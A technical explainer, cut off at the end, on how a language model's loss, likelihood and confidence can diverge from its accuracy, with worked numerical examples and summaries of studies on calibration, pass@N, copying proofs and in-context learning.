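# When a language model's likelihood improves and its accuracy falls

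## What likelihood, accuracy and confidence measure

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large body of writing to predict each next word from the words before it. People then use it to answer questions, solve problems and write programs, where they care whether the result is correct. A model that predicts text better usually gets more tasks right, but sometimes a model predicts text better, or gives more probability to a correct answer, while getting fewer tasks right. Discussions of these cases easily become confused because "likelihood", "accuracy" and "confidence" each refer to several different measurements.

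### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

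Take the question "What is 17 + 25?" and the written answer "The answer is 42." Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives its five tokens, "The", "answer", "is", "42" and the full stop, the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.13. Products of this kind become tiny for long texts, so researchers work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability:

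NLL = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.9) ≈ 2.04

A lower NLL means the model predicted the text better. Dividing the NLL by the five tokens gives an average of 0.41, the cross-entropy loss. Developers minimise this average both in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and in supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as the exponential of this average, which here is about 1.50. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) interprets perplexity as a branching factor, roughly how many tokens remain plausible at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

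Serrano and colleagues give two reasons why the field did not settle on a simpler measure, how often the model's top guess for the next word is wrong. Some applications offer the user several candidate words, so a right word in second place is still useful, and early models guessed wrong so often that the error rate hardly distinguished between them. They also warn that perplexity depends heavily on the test text. It is lower when that text is more like the training data, and it can approach 1 if the model has memorised the passage.

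### Three likelihoods

A reported likelihood means little unless the reader knows who wrote the text, because the same formula applies to any text. The likelihood of general text is the probability that a model gives to ordinary writing, such as news or computer code, that it did not see in training. Researchers usually report it as a loss or a perplexity averaged over many tokens. Reference likelihood is the probability that a model gives to a correct answer or solution written by someone else. Own-output likelihood is the probability that a model gives to its own answer.

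Likelihood, accuracy and confidence can move independently, as the sum 17 + 25 shows. In this example, the main alternative to the correct answer, "42", is "32", which comes from forgetting to carry the one. The four models below are invented, and to keep the arithmetic short, the answer columns cover only the token that contains the number. Each model outputs its most probable answer.

| Model | Loss on general text | Probability of "42" (reference likelihood) | Probability of "32" | Answer given | Own-output likelihood |
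|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 42, right | 0.40 |
| B | 2.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 32, wrong | 0.50 |
| C | 2.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 42, right | 0.30 |
| D | 2.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 32, wrong | 0.55 |

Model A gets the sum right. Model B has a better likelihood than A on every measure in the table but gets the sum wrong. Model C also predicts general text better than A but gives the right number less probability. It still answers correctly because the rest of its probability is spread over many wrong numbers. Model D has the same reference likelihood as A and a higher own-output likelihood, but its answer is wrong.

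In real models, own-output likelihood is much higher than reference likelihood. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of short questions, scoring each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. When scored with the prompt that had produced the models' answers, those answers averaged 0.732 and the reference answers 0.273. Part of the difference arises because a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference. But own-output likelihood also stayed high on mistakes, averaging 0.658 when the models were wrong and 0.833 when they were right. The reference answers averaged 0.105 on the questions the models got wrong and 0.460 on those they got right.

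### How the choice of an answer changes accuracy

Accuracy is the share of tasks whose final answer is correct, so measuring it requires a way to turn the model's probabilities into an answer. In many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator computes the probability of each listed option as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer.

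Even with this forced choice, evaluators must still decide how to present and score the options, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) explains. In a cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores the full text of each option separately. Alternatively, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model scores only the letters. Scoring full texts puts long options at a disadvantage, because each additional token lowers the total log-probability. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of characters. They can also subtract the log-probability that the option has without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common anyway. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, prescribes the division for some benchmarks, the subtraction for others,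 and neither for two.

Details of the evaluation setup can reverse how models rank. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, which differed only in their training data, under two setups. One used cloze prompts and measured accuracy, while the other used lettered options and measured the probability of the correct answer, which is a reference likelihood. The two setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.6), and the top model under one setup came last under the other. The setups also differed in how they normalised and averaged scores, so the reversal can't be attributed solely to the difference between likelihood and accuracy.

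*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows that accuracy also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option out of four a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options share the remaining 0.6 equally, the right option has the highest probability and the question counts as correct. If one wrong option holds the whole 0.6, the question counts as an error, although the likelihood of the right option is the same. The paper tested the effect of this dependence in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one over the listed options reduced that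 share to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

When a model writes its answer freely, the evaluator must choose a decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed output. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after a temperature below 1 has sharpened the distribution or one above 1 has flattened it. The choice of rule can determine whether accuracy rises or falls. Under greedy decoding, model A in the table gets the sum right and model B gets it wrong, but under sampling at temperature 1, A is right in 40% of draws and B in 45%.

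A more lenient rule, common in programming tests, gives the model N attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. This is pass@N (many papers write pass@k). If a single sample succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the benchmark score is the average over problems, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. With five attempts, A reaches 0.92 and B 0.95. In practice p is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n of samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of N contains at least one of them:

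pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three correct samples out of ten, this estimate gives 0.92 for five attempts, while the naive formula gives 0.83. The estimate assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same prompt, and that n is reasonably large relative to N. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), some evaluations ignore these conditions.

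Accuracy depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Codex, which Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and only one of them has to succeed.

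### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Confidence is a score meant to indicate how likely a particular answer is to be right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods for estimating confidence without extra training into those that use token probabilities, those that compare repeated answers, and those that have the model state its confidence in words.

Token confidence is own-output likelihood used as a score. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals one divided by the perplexity of the answer. For "The answer is 42." this is 0.66, although the model gave the number itself a probability of only 0.40, so the score depends on which tokens are averaged. It depends even more on the text before the answer. The same answers averaged 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had elicited them. A company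 that sells access to a model may not reveal token probabilities.

Measuring stated confidence requires no such access. An evaluator prompts the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. That probability is generated text, and it varies with things other than correctness. When Kim and Kang had models rate the same correct answer in two accepted forms, the stated confidence differed by 0.114 on average.

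Agreement between repeated samples is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If we drew fifty answers from model A, about twenty would be "42", an agreement of 0.40. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that the minimum possible agreement depends on the task. With four options it cannot fall below about a quarter, but it can fall much lower on competition problems whose answer is any whole number from 0 to 999. High agreement does not guarantee a right answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

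### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so about 70% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

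Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.60 each | 0.60 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second model | 0.95 each | 0.90 each | 0.33 | 1 |

The first model gives every answer the same score. That score matches its accuracy, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but the scores are useless for deciding which answers to trust. The second model is badly overconfident. All ten of its answers fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 0.93 and accuracy is 0.60. Yet a cut-off at 0.92 would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling the scores could repair the second model's calibration, but it couldn't help the first model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because all its scores would still be equal.

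Both measures require the confidence score and the correctness label to refer to the same answer. This is easy to get wrong when different prompts produce the scores. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated and token confidence on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In the African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, whereas in English the two were about equal. But the two prompts produced the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions. The study therefore evaluated each confidence score against the answers from the same prompt, and checked that stated confidence still had the higher ECE on questions where the two answers matched.

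### Which likelihood, on which data

To make the claim "the likelihood rose and the accuracy fell" precise, we can ask whether a change lowers both the NLL of a specified text and the share of correct answers under a specified way of choosing them. The change might be more training, a larger model, or more demonstrations (solved examples placed in the prompt). The text might be general writing, reference answers or the model's own output. We can also ask whether both figures come from the same data.

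Likelihood and accuracy are often measured on different datasets. Chen and colleagues measured loss on held-out code from GitHub and accuracy on 164 programming problems they had written by hand. Both improved smoothly as the models grew. If one had improved while the other got worse, the difference between the datasets would have been an obvious possible explanation.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, measured likelihood and accuracy on the same items, so a difference in test items can't explain why the two disagree. They trained a small model to report whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. For each copy they measured accuracy and the loss on the correct outputs, which is lower when reference likelihood is higher. On new strings of the lengths used in training,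 up to 16 digits, copies with lower loss were almost always more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

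## Why a lower loss need not mean more correct answers

A model's cross-entropy loss can fall while it gets fewer answers right, even on the same questions. This can happen because the loss averages over every token of a text, although a few tokens may decide whether the answer is correct. The loss also depends on how much probability the model gives its top-ranked answers, whereas accuracy under greedy decoding depends only on which answers those are. In the examples below, a lower loss means a higher reference likelihood.

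### Averaging over tokens

Suppose a written solution to a mathematics problem is 100 tokens long. Of these, 95 are routine, such as the words that link one step to the next, and 5 are decisive, such as the choice of a formula or a digit in an intermediate result. After more training, the model predicts the routine tokens better and the decisive ones worse. The numbers are invented, and the NLL is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

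| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of each routine token | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| NLL of each decisive token | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average NLL (cross-entropy loss) | 0.215 | 0.145 |
| NLL of the whole solution | 21.5 | 14.5 |
| Probability of each decisive token | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Chance of sampling all five decisive tokens | 8.2% | 0.7% |

The average loss per token is (95 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.215 before the extra training and (95 × 0.10 + 5 × 1.00) / 100 = 0.145 after it. The chance of sampling all five decisive tokens is e^(−5 × 0.50), or about 8.2%, before and e^(−5 × 1.00), or about 0.67%, after. So the loss falls by about a third while the chance of a correct solution falls to about a twelfth of what it was.

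Even the probability of the complete reference solution rises, by a factor of about 1,100. That probability is tiny in both cases because any harmless change of wording counts as a failure. Most of the improvement comes from matching the reference's wording more closely, which doesn't improve accuracy. The calculation assumes that a solution is correct exactly when it has the right tokens at the five decisive points, and that their probabilities don't depend on the wording around them. In practice, though, a model can correct a slip later or reach the answer by another route.

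With greedy decoding, the same change can make the model fail this problem every time. Before the extra training, each of the five decisive tokens has a probability of 0.61, so no alternative can be more likely and the model gets all five right. Afterwards each has a probability of 0.37, and a single wrong token could have as much as 0.63. If a wrong token is more likely than the correct one at any of the five points, the solution is wrong. If the remaining probability is instead spread thinly over many tokens at all five points, the greedy solution is still correct.

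With 19 routine tokens for each decisive one, a fall of 0.01 nats in the routine NLL cancels a rise of 0.19 nats in the decisive NLL. The improvement on routine tokens in the example could have offset a rise in the decisive NLL all the way to 2.40, at which point the chance of getting all five right is about six in a million. In general, if a share f of the tokens is decisive, the loss falls whenever

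(1 − f) × (fall in routine NLL) > f × (rise in decisive NLL)

The smaller f is, the less the loss reveals about the tokens that matter, and f can be very small indeed in long documents.

The chance of a correct solution drops so steeply because every decisive step has to be right. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, makes this point about long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can send everything after it off track. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the idea into a formula that converts loss into accuracy:

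accuracy ≈ (e^(−loss))^(number of tokens that must be right)

Schaeffer and colleagues used the formula to explain why accuracy at arithmetic can seem to jump as models grow, although the loss improves smoothly. The formula treats all tokens as equally difficult and independent, though the researchers acknowledge that tokens are not independent. It suited their arithmetic tests, in which every digit had to be right, and accuracy did fall roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. But it fails for the 100-token solution. With five tokens that must be right, it predicts that accuracy will rise from 34% to 48%.

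Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the decisive tokens separately. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts, one correct and one incorrect, that differ in a few "pivotal" tokens. It counts the model as accurate when the correct prompt has the lower perplexity. It then measures how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the pivotal tokens, since small differences elsewhere in the text could produce the same result. Someone must identify the pivotal tokens in advance, which is much easier for two nearly identical prompts than for a long solution that could go wrong in many places.

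### Averaging over problems

Averaging over problems can hide a decline in the same way. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Coverage Principle* with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They trained it to find paths through graphs, which are networks of numbered points joined by links. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data gave only one as the correct answer. A rule based on odd and even numbers determined that path in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but this was too hard for the model to learn.

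As training continued, the model's predictions moved steadily closer to the training data on average, but its coverage improved at first and then got worse. Coverage is better when there are fewer problems on which the model gives the reference path a probability of at most 1/N, since N attempts may well miss such a path. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than average closeness to the training data did. According to Chen and colleagues, coverage was best midway through training, when the model handled both kinds of graph equally well. Reducing the loss further meant doing worse on the rarer kind.

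Suppose, as a simplification, that the model can't tell which rule applies. It gives probability q to the path that follows the common rule, which applies in 90% of cases, and 1 − q to the path that follows the rare one. Its loss is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9.

| q | Loss | Correct with one sample | Correct within ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% | 99.9% |
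| 0.9 | 0.325 | 82% | 96.5% |

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the loss and makes a single attempt much more likely to succeed. But it makes it less likely that at least one of ten attempts will succeed, because the model almost never tries the path that is right for the rare graphs. So whether loss and accuracy disagree can depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

### How confidence changes the loss

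Loss and accuracy can diverge even when every answer is a single token. Veličković and colleagues analyse a model that answers questions with two possible answers. It has accuracy a and always gives the answer it prefers the same probability, 1 − γ, which is its confidence. When the model is right, the correct answer has probability 1 − γ, and when it is wrong, the correct answer has only γ. The average NLL of the correct answers is therefore

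L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

An underconfident model might be right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.60, while a calibrated model might be right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.75.

| | Underconfident model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| NLL when right | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| NLL when wrong | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Loss (L) | 0.592 | 0.562 |

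The calibrated model makes more mistakes and has a higher loss on each one. Its overall loss is still lower because most of its answers are right, and its loss on each of those is 0.22 nats lower.

How inaccurate could a model with a confidence of 0.75 be before its loss exceeded 0.592? Setting the loss of the new model equal to L and solving for its accuracy, a′, gives the critical accuracy:

a′ = (L + ln γ′) / (ln γ′ − ln(1 − γ′))

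Here γ′ is one minus the new model's confidence. With L = 0.592 and γ′ = 0.25, this comes to (0.592 − 1.386) / (−1.386 + 0.288), or about 0.723. Any model with a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy between 0.723 and 0.80 has a lower loss than the underconfident model but gets fewer answers right.

Repeating the calculation for other levels of confidence gives what Veličković and colleagues call an iso-perplexity curve, which joins all the combinations of confidence and accuracy that have the same loss.

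| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical accuracy | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.873 |

Models above the curve have a lower loss than the underconfident model, and models below it have a higher one. The curve slopes down at first, so a model can become more confident and less accurate and still lower its loss. The curve is lowest where confidence and accuracy are equal, at about 0.721, and then climbs. At a confidence of 0.99, a model that is right 87% of the time has a higher loss than the underconfident model, which is right 80% of the time. As confidence approaches 1, so does the critical accuracy, because a wrong answer given with near certainty has a very large NLL.

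The low point of the curve arises because cross-entropy loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to improve training. Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible adjustment of the model's probabilities would remove, and refinement error is the part that would remain. The underconfident model's loss of 0.592 consists of 0.092 from calibration and 0.500 from refinement. The calibrated model has no calibration error, so all of its 0.562 loss comes from refinement. Its predictions separate right from wrong less well, but its better calibration more than makes up for this.

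Anyone who sees the loss fall can therefore check the result by recalibrating both models before comparing them. Temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities by a common factor, leaves its preferred answers unchanged and so does not affect accuracy in this setting. It would raise the underconfident model's confidence to 0.80 and lower its loss to 0.500, below that of the calibrated model, so the more accurate model would also have the lower loss.

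Recalibration doesn't always restore agreement between loss and accuracy, though, because real models are more confident about some questions than others. Suppose a model is certain and always right on half of its questions, and is 55% confident and right 55% of the time on the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, with an accuracy of 77.5% and a loss of 0.344. The recalibrated model is right more often, 80% of the time, but its loss is higher, at 0.500. The first model has the lower loss because its confidence scores distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

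Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different points in training. In one experiment, a network learning to classify small photographs reached its lowest total loss when neither error was at its minimum. They therefore recommend stopping training when refinement error is lowest and correcting calibration afterwards. Their main demonstration uses image classifiers trained on the same data many times. This resembles fine-tuning a language model more than pretraining one, since a model usually sees most of its pretraining text only once.

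### How far loss and accuracy can diverge

For short answers, a low enough loss guarantees high accuracy. Let S be the NLL of a whole reference answer, summed rather than averaged over its tokens, including the token that ends it. Greedy decoding reproduces the reference unless, at some point, another token is at least as probable as the reference token. At the first such point, the reference token has a probability of at most one half, because the two probabilities can't add up to more than one. Its NLL is therefore at least ln 2. No other token has a negative NLL, so S is at least ln 2 whenever greedy decoding fails to reproduce the reference.

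A greedy error therefore requires S ≥ ln 2. Because S is never negative, only a limited share of questions can have such a high value if the mean is low. By Markov's inequality,

greedy error rate ≤ (mean S) / ln 2

Under sampling at temperature 1, the chance of reproducing the reference is exactly e^(−S). The average of e^(−S) over the questions is at least e raised to minus the average S, because the exponential function is convex (Jensen's inequality). So

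sampling accuracy ≥ e^(−mean S)

Both results count only the reference itself as correct. If other wordings are also acceptable, the true accuracy can be higher but not lower.

| Mean S | Greedy error rate at most | Sampling accuracy at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 43% | 74% |
| 14.5 | no limit | 0.00005% |

Within these bounds, the loss and accuracy can fall together. A model with S = 0.30 on every question makes no greedy errors, since 0.30 is below ln 2. Another model could have a mean S of 0.10 and still get 14% of the questions wrong, if S is just above ln 2 on those and close to zero on the others. So mean S could fall by two-thirds while accuracy dropped from 100% to 86%. Accuracy could not be lower than about 86% at that loss, and it must approach 100% as mean S approaches zero.

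The greedy bound works in only one direction, because a model can be right even when S exceeds ln 2. Model C in the previous section, for example, got the sum right while giving the correct number a probability of only 0.30. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a related objection to measuring multiple-choice performance by the perplexity of the correct option, arguing that the measure should reflect whether the model distinguishes that option from the incorrect ones.

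A model can even have a high loss and perfect accuracy. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a transformer, built by hand, that correctly decides whether a string contains an odd number of ones. It was right on every string tested, up to 1,000 digits long. But it gives the right answer a probability only slightly above one half, and the margin shrinks as strings get longer. For a string of 99 digits, the probability is at most about 0.50005. The loss per string therefore approaches ln 2, the same as for a coin toss.

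*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) had already proved that, under certain assumptions, the loss of any transformer on this task must approach chance level as the strings grow. One assumption is that small changes inside the network have limited effects. Chiang and Cholak avoided this assumption by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, in an idealised form that can magnify arbitrarily small differences. They could then make the loss as small as they liked without changing the network's answers.

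Neither bound guarantees anything useful about the final answer of a long solution, even when the loss per token is low. The 100-token solution with a loss of 0.145 per token has S = 14.5. The upper limit on its greedy error rate is S/ln 2, or about 2,100%, and its guaranteed sampling accuracy is about one in two million. To guarantee a greedy error rate below 10%, mean S would have to be below 0.069. For 100-token solutions, that requires a loss below 0.0007 per token, or an average token probability above about 0.9993. No model can predict ordinary explanations that closely, because a writer could have phrased them in many ways.

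Allowing the model more attempts at each problem does not remove the difficulty. By the same argument as for greedy decoding, if N is the number of attempts, the share of problems on which the reference has a probability of 1/N or less is at most (mean S) / ln N. With a mean S of 14.5, N would have to be about four trillion to guarantee that the reference has a probability above 1/N on even half of the problems. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues derive a more general version of this result and point out that the loss of a whole answer usually grows with its length, so the number of attempts needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with length.

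In practice, models often do much better than these guarantees. In another of Chen and colleagues' graph experiments, the average gap between the model and the training data grew in proportion to the length of the path, but coverage did not get worse. Most of the gap came from a small share of graphs in which an unlearnable rule chose between valid routes. Longer paths contained more of these choices, which raised the average for the whole dataset. The model quickly learned the simpler graphs, which made up 94% of the data. So a model with a large S on long answers can have either good or poor accuracy.

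### A proof that uses copied strings

Veličković and colleagues prove that a transformer that copies one long string very well must fail to copy another, and that this failure barely affects its average loss. The model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, then must write the same string again. The answer counts as correct only if every digit matches.

The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). Suppose two prompts have the same length and end in the same token. For any tolerance ε, there is a share δ such that if the prompts differ in at most that share of their tokens, the model's output probabilities differ by at most ε. δ depends on the model but not on prompt length. Roughly, this is because a transformer combines earlier tokens by taking weighted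 averages, so a few changed tokens have little influence among many unchanged ones.

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use only the tokens up to that point. It also requires the numbers that represent each token's position, called positional encodings, to be compact, meaning that they stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes. Pasten and colleagues note that the widely used sinusoidal and rotary encodings meet this requirement, but methods that scale attention with the logarithm of the text's length do not.

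For the copying result, Veličković and colleagues also assume greedy decoding, and a limit on how close to zero any computed probability can get. Most importantly, they assume that there is some infinite string, such as an endless row of zeros, of which the model can copy every beginning, however long. At each step it must give the right digit a probability above one half by at least a fixed margin. The argument then runs as follows:

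1. Take the first N digits of that string, and change one digit to make a second string.
2. If N is large enough, one digit is less than the share δ of the prompt, so the model's output probabilities hardly change.
3. The digits of the original string are therefore still the most probable ones. Given the second string, the model writes out the first, which is wrong in exactly one place.
4. The NLL is large at that digit and nearly unchanged at all the others. As N grows, the one large value makes less and less difference to the average.

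Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each unchanged digit and 0.001 to the changed one. The average NLL of the second string is then 0.079 at 100 digits, 0.017 at 1,000 and 0.011 at 10,000, compared with 0.010 for the original string, which the model copies correctly. If the model is completely certain about the original string, the average for the second string approaches zero as the string gets longer, but the model still copies it incorrectly at every length. The changed digit alone contributes 6.9 to the total NLL, which is consistent with the bound that an error requires S ≥ ln 2.

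In their proof, Veličković and colleagues compute the loss from the probability of each reference digit given the digits that the model itself has written, including any mistakes. Ordinary training and evaluation use the reference's earlier digits instead. The proof still measures the likelihood of the reference's digits, so this is not own-output likelihood. This choice simplifies the proof because the model's output after the changed digit is the same for both strings. It makes no difference to the loss if the changed digit is the last one and the model has copied all the earlier digits correctly. If the change comes earlier, the ordinary loss would differ, but the averaging argument should still work. The continuity theorem would then fail to cover only one more digit, the one immediately after the change.

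Sampling makes the conclusion less certain. If the model gives each wrong digit a probability of at most γ, its chance of making any error in the original string is at most N × γ, a bound that grows with length. For the model to write the original string reliably when given the changed one, the small shifts in probability must also be negligible when multiplied by N. The continuity theorem implies that the shifts shrink as the string gets longer, but not that they shrink fast enough for this.

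Veličković and colleagues also infer that as the average loss on the changed string approaches zero, so does the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust the model. Only one digit in N still needs correcting, so training on a long string that the model copies wrongly does very little to fix the mistake.

The team tested the copying result on a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 digits, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose language model from Google. They compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the output probabilities for the two prompts became more alike, and the average losses converged. The probability of continuing the string of zeros mostly stayed high, while the probability of writing the final one fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier but still followed the predicted general trends. Gemma has a much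 larger vocabulary than the model in the proof, and it sometimes predicted the end of the copy too early, apparently because it had miscounted the zeros.

Pasten and colleagues tested continuity on its own in a range of language models. They asked each model to continue a row of 190 zeros, then changed one digit at a random position before the last. In 100 such trials per model, the change never altered the next token. Changes near the end of the row had the most effect, and early ones had almost none. In a more practical test, they gave models 100 short Python functions, each in a working version and a version with one token changed to cause a syntax error. Meta's Llama 3 8B responded differently to the two versions in 21% of cases, and Microsoft's phi-4 in none. Continuity could explain these low rates, but so could an inability to spot syntax errors.

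The proof compares two strings under one model rather than two models on the same strings, so it does not show that a model with a lower loss will be less accurate overall. It proves that at least one failing string exists, but it does not show that such strings are common or give the length at which the problem begins. It also assumes that the model answers directly. Pasten and colleagues note that their theorem no longer applies if the model can write intermediate reasoning that grows with input length.

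### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

The experiment by Veličković and colleagues on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), described in the previous section, does compare different models on the same questions. The models were about 50 saved copies from a single training run. On strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower loss were also more accurate, but on 128-digit strings the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. This is the reverse of a model improving its loss while getting fewer answers right.

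The iso-perplexity curves show how a less accurate model can have a lower loss. A model that is right 50% of the time with a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.714. A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.90 has a loss of 0.765, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Anyone choosing between the two by loss would therefore pick the less accurate one. At a confidence of 0.90, the second model would need an accuracy of 72% to match the first model's loss.

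To see whether confidence played this role, Veličković and colleagues measured the average entropy of each copy's predictions, which is lower when the model is more confident. On the shorter strings, entropy fell as loss and accuracy improved. On the longer strings, copies with low entropy could keep their accuracy while their loss rose sharply, and the most accurate copy had one of the lowest entropies. This fits the explanation that the copies, whether they had learned the parity rule or a shortcut, became confident on familiar lengths and stayed confident on unfamiliar ones, where they made more mistakes.

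The evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task, and the 50 copies are far from independent, because successive copies from the same run resemble one another. The entropy measurements show only that confidence and high loss occurred together. Recalibrating each copy on 128-digit strings and measuring the loss again would be a more direct test. If misplaced confidence caused the disagreement, the more accurate copies should tend to have lower losses after recalibration.

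## Experiments that add demonstrations or lengthen the prompt

Changing only the prompt gives a cleaner comparison of likelihood with accuracy than changing the model, because the weights stay fixed. Researchers place demonstrations (solved examples) before a new question (the query), and the model adapts to the task without further training, which is called in-context learning. If extra demonstrations made the correct answers more probable but the model got fewer of the same queries right, neither a change in training nor different test items could explain the disagreement.

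### What to measure

A prompt might contain 20 solved arithmetic problems followed by an unsolved one, the query. An experimenter can measure how well the model predicts the twentieth solution after reading the first 19 (the likelihood of a later demonstration), the probability it assigns to the correct answer to the query (the reference likelihood), and whether the model's own answer is right.

After a few demonstrations, the model has seen the layout, stock phrases and usual length of a solution, which can make later demonstrations easier to predict even if its arithmetic has not improved. The likelihood of a full reference solution can also improve for this reason, because routine tokens dominate the average over tokens. Short answers, such as one-word labels, mostly avoid this problem.

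With one-word labels, a single prompt also provides measurements for every number of demonstrations, because the model computes probabilities at every position. The tenth demonstration, for example, serves as a query with nine demonstrations before it. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) used this method in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* to track accuracy, log-likelihood and entropy from no demonstrations up to the most that would fit.

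### Where likelihood and accuracy rise together

Kossen and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families on nine classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The prompt could hold between 13 and 140 demonstrations, depending on the model and task. They rescaled the probabilities of the permitted labels to sum to one, so a model gained nothing just by learning which words could serve as labels.

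On film reviews with correct labels, accuracy and the likelihood of the correct label both rose as more demonstrations were added, and entropy fell. Accuracy soon levelled off, but likelihood kept improving, which can happen when a model assigns more probability to answers it already gets right.

Accuracy and likelihood also rose together on a task that the models could not have seen in training. Kossen and colleagues had the models identify who wrote each message in a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. With more examples, the Llama 2 models became more accurate and assigned a higher likelihood to the correct author. The paper describes no case in which likelihood rose while accuracy fell.

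### What changed labels do

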